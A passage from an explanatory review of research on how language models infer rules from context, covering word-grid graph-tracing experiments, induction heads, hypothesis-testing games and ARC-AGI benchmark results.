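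As with the unfamiliar die, a model that only chooses among known characters should eventually stop improving, while one that works out the character from the prompt should keep improving. If a model failed, researchers would need to check whether it could apply the rule when told what it was, since models also had trouble with odd and even numbers in Gao and Gao's tests.

Researchers could get further evidence by inserting the invented character's hidden state into a prompt without examples. If the model then produced approval of the burglars and criticism of the nurses, the hidden state would have contained the character's rule.

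## Rules and structure learned from context, and whether they are used

An invented character would test whether a model can work out a rule that exists only in the prompt. Researchers have already run a similar test with invented maps. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"), placed everyday words at random on a grid. They then took a random walk over it, moving one step up, down, left or right at a time and writing down each word they reached. Their test, graph tracing, could use a grid like this:

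```
lamp    river   coat    tiger
cloud   spoon   ladder  salt
drum    maple   fig     window
stone   copper  oyster  train
```

A walk might begin "cloud spoon river coat ladder spoon maple drum". The model sees only the walk and has to continue it with a neighbour of the last word, in this case "cloud", "maple" or "stone".

Park and colleagues mainly used Llama-3.1-8B and walks of up to 1,400 words. They averaged each word's hidden states over the last 50 words of the walk, then plotted the averages in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. After a long enough walk, the 16 points in a late layer formed a slightly distorted grid, with neighbouring words next to each other. When the words were arranged in a ring or a honeycomb, the plots showed those shapes instead. Other Llama and Gemma models also produced plots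 that matched the arrangement of the words.

The model can't have memorised this geometry in training, because the words' meanings don't determine which words are neighbours. There are about 21 trillion ways to place 16 words on the grid, or 2.6 trillion if rotations and reflections count as the same. But only the assignment of words to places is new, since the words are familiar and training text contains plenty of grids.

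A model can partly keep a familiar arrangement when the context gives a new one. When Park and colleagues shuffled the days of the week around a ring, the two directions of greatest variation in the model's representations still showed the usual order. The next two showed the new order, and with enough context the model followed it in its predictions. *Context Is King* (2026), however, reports that hidden states shift away from familiar relations when the context directly specifies conflicting ones.

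### Measuring the match

Researchers use two measures of how well hidden states match a layout. Dirichlet energy adds up the squared distances between the hidden states of neighbouring words:

energy = Σ (distance between the hidden states of i and j)², over all neighbours i and j

Dividing this by the same sum over all pairs of words gives the normalised energy, which a model can't lower just by shrinking every distance. A low value means neighbours are close together compared with other words.

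Lepori and colleagues also use distance correlation, the correlation between how far apart two words' hidden states are and how many steps separate the words on the grid. A value of 1 is a perfect match.

Take the four words in the top left corner, and suppose that each hidden state has only two numbers. At first the hidden states reflect meaning, so the household objects are close together, as are the two words from nature. Later they reflect the grid:

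```
by meaning:  lamp (0, 0)   spoon (0, 1)   river (3, 0)   cloud (3, 1)
by grid:     lamp (0, 0)   river (1, 0)   cloud (0, 1)   spoon (1, 1)
```

| Pair | Steps on the grid | Squared distance, by meaning | Squared distance, by grid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| lamp, river | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| lamp, cloud | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| river, spoon | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| cloud, spoon | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| lamp, spoon | 2 | 1 | 2 |
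| river, cloud | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The first four pairs are neighbours, so the normalised energy falls from 38/40 (0.95) to 4/8 (0.50), the lowest possible value for this layout. The distance correlation rises from almost −1 to 1.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the energy reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions began to improve rapidly. Park and colleagues concluded that the model first learns the layout, which enables it to predict valid neighbours. But the order of events doesn't establish that learning the layout caused the improvement.

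### Copying neighbours can produce the same map

Any word that has followed "spoon" in the walk is a neighbour of "spoon". A model can therefore continue the walk without a map by looking up what came after earlier occurrences of the current word, as induction heads do.

Park and colleagues considered this possibility and calculated how fast accuracy would rise if the model could copy any neighbour that had appeared once or twice. The model's accuracy followed neither predicted curve, rising slowly at first and then faster. However, the calculation assumes that copying works fully after one or two appearances. In Niu and colleagues' tests, the instruction-trained Llama copied much more readily after a two-word match than after a one-word match, so a slow start is compatible with copying.

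In *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, Arditi (2026) tested the copying explanation by disabling attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B. The intact model gave valid neighbours a total probability of about 90%. Disabling the 32 strongest induction heads, out of 1,024, reduced this to about 40%. Disabling the 32 strongest previous-token heads, which carry information from each word to the next, reduced it to about 30%. Disabling 32 random heads reduced it only to about 85%.

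The grid picture remained after the induction heads were removed, but not after the previous-token heads were. Arditi's explanation is that previous-token heads mix each word's hidden state with that of the word before it, which is always a neighbour on the grid. Averaged over many visits, the hidden states for neighbours such as "lamp" and "river" each contain some of the other, so they become more alike.

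To check that this could produce a grid, Arditi gave 16 words random hidden states of 4,096 numbers and mixed them once:

new state = old state + average of the neighbours' old states

The random states showed no pattern, but the mixed ones formed a clear grid. The four-word example works the same way. Start with states that are all equally far apart, so that they carry no trace of the layout:

```
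         before          after
lamp     (1, 0, 0, 0)    (1, ½, 0, ½)
river    (0, 1, 0, 0)    (½, 1, ½, 0)
spoon    (0, 0, 1, 0)    (0, ½, 1, ½)
cloud    (0, 0, 0, 1)    (½, 0, ½, 1)
```

After mixing, the squared distance is 1 between neighbours and 2 between the other pairs, as in the perfect square above. Low energy and a high distance correlation are therefore weak evidence that a model has worked out the whole layout.

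Arditi acknowledges that this account doesn't explain why the grid becomes clear only after many words, even though previous-token heads are active from the start of the walk. The delay isn't due to larger samples, since Park and colleagues always averaged over the last 50 words. Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025) offer a possible explanation in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*. They assume that attention spreads over many earlier occurrences of related words, such as neighbours. In a simplified transformer, each word's hidden state then settles as the walk gets longer, and further layers repeat the averaging until the states reflect the layout. They didn't explain why attention should follow this pattern, but their assumption accounted for more than 70% of the attention connections they found in real models.

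### Evidence for more than copying

Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, tested whether the model's predictions depend on the grid pattern by deleting the three directions that best captured it. The probability the model gave to valid neighbours fell from 89.4% to 69.5%, while deleting three random directions had no effect. Disabling 32 copying heads instead reduced the probability to 28%, and doing both reduced it to 20%, barely above the 18.8% expected by chance. Ransome concludes that the grid pattern is a significant part of how the copying heads contribute to the predictions.

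Park and colleagues had instead changed the last word's hidden state along two or three directions to match another word's position on the map. With three directions, the model's top prediction on the grid was a neighbour of that other word 68% of the time, compared with 17% without the change.

Both experiments have the same weakness. The directions that separate 16 words on a map also help identify each word. Deleting them could make it harder for the model to recognise the current word, and changing them could make later layers treat "lamp" as "fig". An induction head would then look up the wrong word's neighbours. Random directions are a poor control for this because they contain very little information about the words.

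Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, mixed walks over a grid of 16 words with walks over a ring of the same words. When each layout supplied half of the text, the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B showed both layouts, in separate sets of directions. The researchers argue that copying would have blended the two layouts into one.

They also paired grid prompts with ring prompts that ended in the same word. Transferring the last hidden state from the grid prompt to the ring prompt in a very late layer shifted the model's preference almost entirely to the grid's neighbours. The shift even favoured neighbours that had never appeared side by side in the ring prompt. But the grid prompt was 1,400 words long, so it almost certainly showed those pairs. The model could have copied the answer from the grid prompt, and the transferred state could have carried that answer into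 the ring prompt. In a middle layer, the transfer had about 60% of the full effect, and the model still didn't favour the unseen neighbours. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that copying and inference about structure work together, but copying could explain much of this evidence.

Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, made copying harder. Each place on their grid had four words with related meanings, such as four animals or four foods, and each step of the walk used one of the four at random. They also left out certain word pairs, so that "dog" might never come before "bread" even though the animals were next to the foods. Gemma 2's 27-billion-parameter model still gave the neighbours in these missing pairs higher scores than words from places further away, though the gap was smaller than for pairs that appeared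 in the walk.

An induction head that matches exact words can't do this. The meaning-based induction heads that Feucht and colleagues found might be able to, because the model could have seen "cat" before "bread" and treated "dog" as similar to "cat". Placing unrelated words together would make this shortcut much less useful. Hosseini and colleagues also didn't intervene on the hidden states, so their experiment doesn't show whether the model used the geometry.

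### The same walk with a delayed answer

Lepori and colleagues tested whether models can use a layout for anything besides immediately continuing the walk. They used Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. They placed the words on a 4-by-4 or 5-by-5 grid, or on a line of 16 or 25 words. For the lines, the prompt listed random pairs of neighbours instead of a walk. They ran 1,000 random placements per condition and chose the walk lengths that gave the best distance correlation.

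In one condition, the walk was part of the model's own reply, and the model continued it. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, and the model had to give the next word in its reply, which added only a few formatting tokens between the last word of the walk and the answer. Models reliably predicted a valid neighbour in the first condition but struggled in the second.

The hidden states matched the layout about equally well in both conditions, and slightly better in the one where models struggled. Models still struggled when given walks of 1,500 words. Lepori and colleagues conclude that models largely fail to use these representations when they need them later.

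Copying would lead to the same failure, because in the delayed condition an induction head would start from a formatting marker that never appeared in the walk. The model would first have to retrieve the last word and then look up its neighbours. It might fail to retrieve the word even if it had a usable map, and comparing the geometry in the two conditions can't rule that out.

### Applying a rule to the grid

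Their second test, adaptive world modelling, requires the model to use the layout for a different task. After the walk, the prompt gives examples of a rule that links positions on the grid, such as "two steps down":

```
lamp → drum
salt → train
coat → fig
spoon →
```

The answer is "copper". The walk never shows "spoon" next to "copper", so the model can't copy the pair. It also has to infer from the examples which direction the rule uses, because rotating the grid doesn't change the walk.

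On the 4-by-4 grid, the open models reached about 40% at best, for both one-step and two-step rules. For one-step rules, a model could do nearly as well by choosing at random among the neighbours it had seen. The 12 words that have another word below them have two, three or four neighbours each, so a random choice would be correct 33.3% of the time on average. The same calculation gives 31.2% for the larger grid, and 53.3% and 52.1% for the two lines.

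Neighbours are never correct for the two-step rule, but a model can still narrow down the answer by elimination. The rule has only eight possible pairs on the 4-by-4 grid, which together use all 16 words once. The prompt gave six of these pairs and then asked about a word from a seventh. That leaves three unused words, so a model could score 33% by guessing among them, without knowing anything about the layout. A score of 40% is therefore weak evidence of a usable map.

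Lepori and colleagues tested whether the rule was the obstacle by stating each word's coordinates in the prompt. Accuracy was usually much higher, and some models exceeded 75% on the 4-by-4 grid with both rules. These models could evidently infer and apply the rule when they were given the layout as coordinates.

The hidden states for the same words also matched the grid less well in the rule examples than in the walk. Lepori and colleagues take this to mean that the models weren't carrying the layout over to the new task. Arditi's account also predicts the weaker match, because in "lamp → drum" the word before "drum" is no longer one of its neighbours.

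### Results from reasoning models

Lepori and colleagues gave the same rule tests to GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These 2025 models write out their reasoning before they answer, so they could in principle list the neighbours and reconstruct the layout in words. They usually did better than the open models on lines, but their accuracy collapsed on grids.

The two Gemini models solved the rule tasks almost perfectly when the prompt stated the layout. Like the open models, they had trouble working out a layout they could use from the walk. Most of the four models could name a valid next word, even on grids, so they had learned at least some pairs of neighbours.

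Lepori and colleagues also asked the Gemini models to describe the structure behind a walk. They counted a description as correct if it mentioned a grid of the right size, even if it put no words in the right place. The models did fairly well but made errors even by this lenient standard. Telling the reasoning models the size of the grid, and that the rule linked positions on it, improved their accuracy on the rule tasks but not to 100%.

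Written reasoning had mixed effects. Limiting Gemini 2.5 Pro to 128 tokens of reasoning often made it less accurate, but Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes improved substantially with no written reasoning. Lepori and colleagues speculate that Flash then had to rely on its hidden states, which may have held a better version of the layout than its written reasoning did.

### Worked problems from other grids

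Accuracy remained poor even when Lepori and colleagues first showed models three solved problems, all on the same 5-by-5 grid as the final question. This suggests that the models' difficulty isn't only in recognising that the rule examples relate to the walk.

Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, had more success by giving models up to 32 solved problems. Each contained a walk, examples of the rule "two steps to the right" and an answer, and each had its own placement of fruit names, so the model couldn't copy answers from earlier problems. The solved problems improved accuracy in three Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, on all five layouts tested. In all, nine models from seven families benefited. The solved problems helped even when their layout had a different shape from the final question's.

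The map itself didn't get better with more solved problems in the context. Matsutani and colleagues trained a probe to reduce each word's hidden state to a few coordinates that placed neighbours close together. The probe separated neighbours from other words about equally well however many solved problems came first, and the Dirichlet energy hardly changed.

However, the information moved to different directions in the hidden states. A probe trained on prompts with solved problems failed on prompts without them. To test whether the models used this information, the researchers repeatedly deleted the directions the probe relied on and compared the damage with that from deleting random directions. The difference was larger when the prompt contained solved problems. The models therefore seem to rely more on layout information after they have seen how to use it.

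This is the best evidence that a representation can have no effect in one prompt and help in another, even when the walk is the same. But Matsutani and colleagues point out that comparing against random directions doesn't rule out that the deletion also removed other information relevant to the task. They also discuss the possibility that solved problems improve results by teaching the model to eliminate words the examples have already used. They report gains on puzzles, web tasks and the board game Othello, but those gains don't show that the models used a map.

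### Networks built to estimate the task

As Han and colleagues found, a model can also have a good estimate and still use it poorly. Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024), in *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?*, tested this with small transformers that they trained from scratch. In an ordinary transformer, a new input can attend directly to the examples, so the network might answer by comparing the input with similar ones. The researchers built a version that prevents this:

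1. One part of the network reads the examples and summarises them in a short list of numbers.
2. Another part receives only this summary and the new input, and makes the prediction.

If the examples follow y = wx, for instance, the natural summary is the weight w. Mittal and colleagues expected that a network that had to infer w would perform better on unfamiliar inputs than one that could rely on similar examples.

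The researchers compared the two designs on regression, classification, visual pattern puzzles, a game of combining stones and potions, and data on the effects of switching off genes. Both designs did well under their training conditions. The researchers then drew regression and classification inputs from a range three times as wide. In the other tasks, they combined familiar parts of the hidden task in new ways, such as switching off a new combination of genes. The design with the summary had no general advantage. Both designs did much worse on the wider regression inputs, and the ordinary transformer lost slightly less accuracy.

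The summary often contained the correct task variables, so it wasn't the problem. In tasks where the researchers knew the true formula, they replaced the second part of the network with it, and accuracy on unfamiliar inputs improved substantially. For example, a network can infer that w is 2 and still get 2 × 9 wrong if it has only learned to multiply by small inputs.

The network does use these summaries, because information from the examples can reach the answer only through them. But it can use them reliably only on inputs like those in training. The experiment doesn't show that language models fail at graph tracing for the same reason.

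*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) gives another reason not to assume that bad behaviour comes from a bad map. It describes networks that use an accurate map but place positions that allow the same next moves close together. The network may then confuse those positions and behave as if its map were incoherent.

### Is there an estimate of the layout?

Copying explains most of what models do when they continue a walk, and many of their failures. It doesn't work when another token separates the last word from the answer, and it can't supply a word two steps away. A model that copies holds information about the layout, but only as separate pairs of neighbours.

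The two-step rule requires more than combining pairs. A model that starts from "spoon" and combines pairs to find its neighbours' neighbours is left with six words: "lamp", "coat", "drum", "fig", "salt" and "copper". To choose "copper" over "salt", it has to work out the direction from the examples and apply it from a different starting point. If researchers have ruled out elimination, success on this rule would be much better evidence of a task estimate than a picture of a grid.

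The improvement with solved problems therefore favours the view that models form some estimate of the layout but can't readily use it outside the context that produced it. If they could only copy and had no usable information about the layout, solved problems from other grids shouldn't make them more dependent on that information. The evidence is still incomplete, because deleting information can lower accuracy without showing what that information represents. Moving "spoon" to another place on the map and getting the answer two steps from there would be more convincing. Park and colleagues' version of that test covered only the next word, where copying can explain the result.

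## Inferring rules by written reasoning

When a model answers straight after the last arrow, its estimate of the task must be in its hidden states. A model that writes out its reasoning first can put part of the estimate into text. Given the word lists, it might write "perhaps the rule is to repeat the longest word", check this against each demonstration, find one that doesn't fit and try another rule. What it writes becomes part of its context, so later tokens can attend to the written rule just as they attend to the demonstrations.

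Written reasoning makes the model's estimate of the rule easier to study, because researchers can read it without a probe and edit it without directly changing the hidden states. It also lets the model take more steps. The number of layers limits how many operations can follow one another in a single pass, but written reasoning can run to thousands of tokens. This doesn't always help: GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 wrote out their reasoning and still did badly on rules about word grids.

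A written rule counts as an estimate of the task only if it meets the same conditions a hidden state must meet. If a model writes down one rule but answers by another, the written rule is an inert representation.

### Choosing what to test

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason showed people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to find the rule the numbers followed, which was "any three increasing numbers". They could propose other triples and learn whether each one fitted. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 6 of Wason's 29 participants got the rule right at their first attempt and 21 got it eventually. People tend to suspect a narrower rule, such as even numbers that go up by two, and to propose triples like 8, 10, 12. These also fit the real rule, so the answer is always yes and people don't learn that their guess is wrong.

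Suppose a similar game starts with 4, 8, 12, and the solver considers six rules equally likely. The table shows what each rule predicts for two possible tests:

| Possible rule | 20, 24, 28 | 1, 2, 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each number is four more than the last | yes | no |
| All are multiples of four | yes | no |
| All are even | yes | no |
| The numbers increase | yes | yes |
| All are positive | yes | yes |
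| The third is the sum of the first two | no | yes |

The test 20, 24, 28 separates one rule from the other five. It will probably leave five rules standing, and it leaves 4.3 on average. The test 1, 2, 3 leaves three whatever the answer, and no other test can do better on average. If the hidden rule is that the numbers increase, the game could continue like this:

| Test | Answer | Rules that still fit |
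| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2, 3 | yes | increasing; positive; third is the sum |
| 5, 3, 1 | no | increasing; third is the sum |
| 1, 5, 9 | yes | increasing |

The solver has one rule left on the list, but "the last number is the largest", which was never on the list, also fits every answer. The triple 3, 1, 5 would distinguish the two rules, but a solver has no reason to try it without having thought of both. A network that averages over two known dice has the same problem when it is given a new die.

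### How well models find hidden rules

Jhaveri and colleagues played games like this with eleven models. Each game alternated between guesses and tests for 45 rounds, and the model succeeded if any of its guesses was right. In a second game, some objects switched on a machine, and the model had to find out which ones and how they combined. The Qwen3 models can answer with or without written reasoning using the same weights, so they give a fairly direct measure of what the reasoning adds. The table shows how many rules they found, in per cent:

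| Model | Numbers, no reasoning | Numbers, reasoning | Machine, no reasoning | Machine, reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 | 21 | 11 | 32 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23 | 34 | 25 | 50 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33 | 41 | 64 | 57 |

Reasoning helped in five of the six comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on the number rules, finding 73% of them. GPT-4o, which answered without extended reasoning, found 11%. It found all of these with its first guess, before running any tests, so those successes can't have come from evidence it gathered.

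The models mostly proposed triples that fitted their current guess. With reasoning, Qwen3-32B proposed about one triple that didn't fit its guess for every seven that did, compared with one for every two without reasoning. It still found more rules with reasoning, so the reasoning must have helped in some other way, perhaps by producing better guesses from the same evidence. Its choice of tests probably still limited its success. Two prompts that encourage people to look for counterexamples raised the average success of the reasoning models from 42% to 56%.

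The 2, 4, 6 puzzle is very likely in models' training data, so *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) replaces the numbers with categories of things. In one game, the model is shown "pocketed bat", "skimmer" and "tarsius glis", which suggest a narrow category such as vertebrates, and has to work out that the rule allows any animal. GPT-5.2-Chat found 75% of the rules within 20 turns, while the best model without extended reasoning found 41%. But two small reasoning models, GPT-5-Nano and Qwen3.5-9B, did worse than every model without extended reasoning. Across the 12 models, those that more often tested items outside the category they had guessed found more rules.

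The new version stops a model from reciting the answer to a famous puzzle. But "animal" is a familiar category, and the rules in Jhaveri and colleagues' number game include familiar ideas such as "all odd". A model can succeed at either game by task retrieval, using the evidence to choose among rules it already has.

### Puzzles with a new rule each time

In the ARC-AGI tests, the rules themselves are meant to be new. François Chollet started the series in 2019, and *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes its three generations. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule might be, for instance, that every shape falls until it hits something. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format but needs several steps of reasoning, and people take about 300 seconds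 per puzzle instead of 30.

Every puzzle has its own rule, and the foundation uses private puzzles for official scores. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. At least two testers solved each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, so all of them can be solved by people, but we don't know how many a typical person would solve. In November 2026, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 and three versions of Gemini 4 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and between 91% and 96% on ARC-AGI-2.

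These scores are weaker evidence of task learning than they would have been in 2019. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, it gave the grids as numbers, without naming the benchmark or explaining which colour each number stood for. The model still used the right colours in its reasoning. The foundation concludes that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC material, and believes that frontier models have trained on huge numbers of similar puzzles, whether or not their developers intended this. A model can know the colour code without having seen the private puzzles, but after enough practice on similar ones, few of their rules may be new to it.

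Some contest entries do not count as in-context learning because they change the model's weights while it works on the test. In 2024, teams using this method, called test-time training, reached 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the examples with games. The model sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. It gets no instructions, so it has to find out what the keys do and what the goal is by acting. Later levels require it to combine what it learned in earlier ones.

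The designers avoided letters, numbers, familiar symbols and similarities to existing games. They also considered two of their games too alike if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate programs combined. Only 25 games are public. The other 110 are private and deliberately use different mechanics.

The score for a level depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people:

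level score = (human actions / model actions)²

A model that takes ten times as many actions as the human baseline scores 1%. Reasoning doesn't count as an action, so a model can check a rule against everything it has already seen without lowering its score.

The human baseline of 100% represents a successful player, not the average of everyone who tried. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. For each level, the baseline is the number of actions taken by a middling or slightly better player among those who completed it.

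At launch, the best model scored 0.5%. By November, the highest scores on ARC Prize's list were close to or at 100%. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, also gives scores for the standard set-up, in which a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep:

| Model | Highest listed score | Standard set-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | 81.2% |
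| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% |

Skill at the older puzzles doesn't guarantee success at the games. Inkling 2 Small and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored similarly on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles (82% and 84%) but very differently on the ARC-AGI-3 games (2.6% and 72.4%). Differences in set-up may explain part of that gap.

The models' notes suggest how they succeed. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra wrote down the mechanics of a game as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of the state and plan moves. It needed fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels, which would be hard by trial and error. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 translated tasks into algebra and wrote equations for reflections. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) welcomes such written models of the world, which he has advocated for years, but considers the robustness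 of the ability an open question.

Other developers build the method into the software around the model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that test ideas about a game with short series of actions, then save confirmed rules and ruled-out hypotheses in files, much the same procedure as in the number game above. The system scored 75.6% on the contest's public leaderboard without training any weights on the test games.

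Because the games are private, the models can't have recalled stored solutions, but they may have practised on similar games, which may account for part of the rise from 0.5% to 100% in eight months. The foundation tries to keep systems built specially for the test off its official leaderboard, but it can't inspect all of a company's training data. The games are also new mainly in how they combine familiar ideas such as gravity, symmetry and objects that block each other. The models evidently work out many of these combinations from what they see.

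### A proof that no training text contained

An open mathematical problem protects against recitation better than a private test does, because nobody has the answer. One example is the cycle double cover conjecture, which mathematicians posed in the 1970s. The conjecture is that if every edge in a network of points and edges lies on at least one loop, we can choose a collection of loops so that each edge lies on exactly two of them. For example, if four points are all joined to each other, the four triangles cover each of the six edges twice.

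GPT-5.6 Sol proved the conjecture in 2026, as OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions. There was no known proof for the model to recite, and a complete proof of such a well-known conjecture is unlikely to have gone unnoticed in its training data. This is stronger evidence against memorisation than correct sums in base 9, which could appear in a textbook.

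The model may have produced the proof by combining techniques from decades of papers on special cases and related problems. Human mathematicians often do the same, so the result could still be called new. But the proof would then show only that the model can combine familiar steps in a new way, which is also the most that the other tests have established.

The proof is also only indirect evidence about whether models infer tasks from context. The conjecture stated exactly what to prove, and proving theorems is a familiar kind of problem, so the model had no hidden rule to discover. A correct proof doesn't show what the network represented while writing it, such as whether its hidden states contained anything like a picture of a graph.

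The same model scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026. Its score tripled after OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning between moves and compressed long histories instead of losing them.

### Does the written rule produce the answer?

ARC Prize made a similar comparison with GPT-6 Astra at several levels of reasoning effort. These are the scores on the private games, in per cent:

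| Reasoning effort | Only chosen notes kept | Reasoning kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

Removing the reasoning between moves changes what the model does. More effort per move makes up for some of the loss, perhaps because the model works out part of its earlier reasoning again or writes better notes.

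But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the written rules. The set-up that keeps reasoning also handles longer conversations, so the model may benefit from remembering what happened in the game as well as what it concluded. Access to past observations can matter too. When a team at Duke University let models search their own history of a game with code, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game.

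Jhaveri and colleagues tested more directly whether the rule a model states is its real hypothesis. They sampled the model's hypothesis repeatedly and found that the rule it had announced generally matched the majority of samples, so the announcements are unlikely to have been random picks from many competing ideas. This doesn't show that the model would use the announced rule to judge new triples. A model's stated rule and its judgments can differ, as they did in the open models that labelled cases correctly but couldn't state the rule.

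The model's choice of tests can't settle this either. If a model writes "multiples of four" and then proposes 1, 2, 3, it may have ignored its own rule or be sensibly trying to refute it. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* compared models' written reasoning with a correct strategy for each public game. This can identify where the reasoning goes wrong, but a model that writes a wrong rule might still be following it faithfully.

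Editing the model's written reasoning would be a better test. After the triple 5, 3, 1 in the number game, "increasing" and "third is the sum" both fit the evidence. Researchers could wait until a model writes down one of these rules, replace it with the other, and ask whether 2, 3, 7 fits, which it does under "increasing" but not under "third is the sum". If the answer matches the new rule, the model is using the written rule, although it might be treating the text as an instruction. If the answer matches the original rule, the model either kept that rule in its hidden states or worked it out again from the triples. Both rules have to fit the earlier answers, because a model that reasons correctly should reject an edit that contradicts them.

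Some developers avoid the problem by making the agent act on its stated rule. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists Retrodict, an agent whose rules must account for the recorded history of a game before it can take another action. Another agent, Tycho, can turn its hypothesis into a program and plan with it. When the program chooses the moves, the stated rule and the applied rule are the same. Tycho scored 100% on the public games, but replaying recorded human moves can achieve the same score, so the result is weak evidence of its ability to learn new rules.
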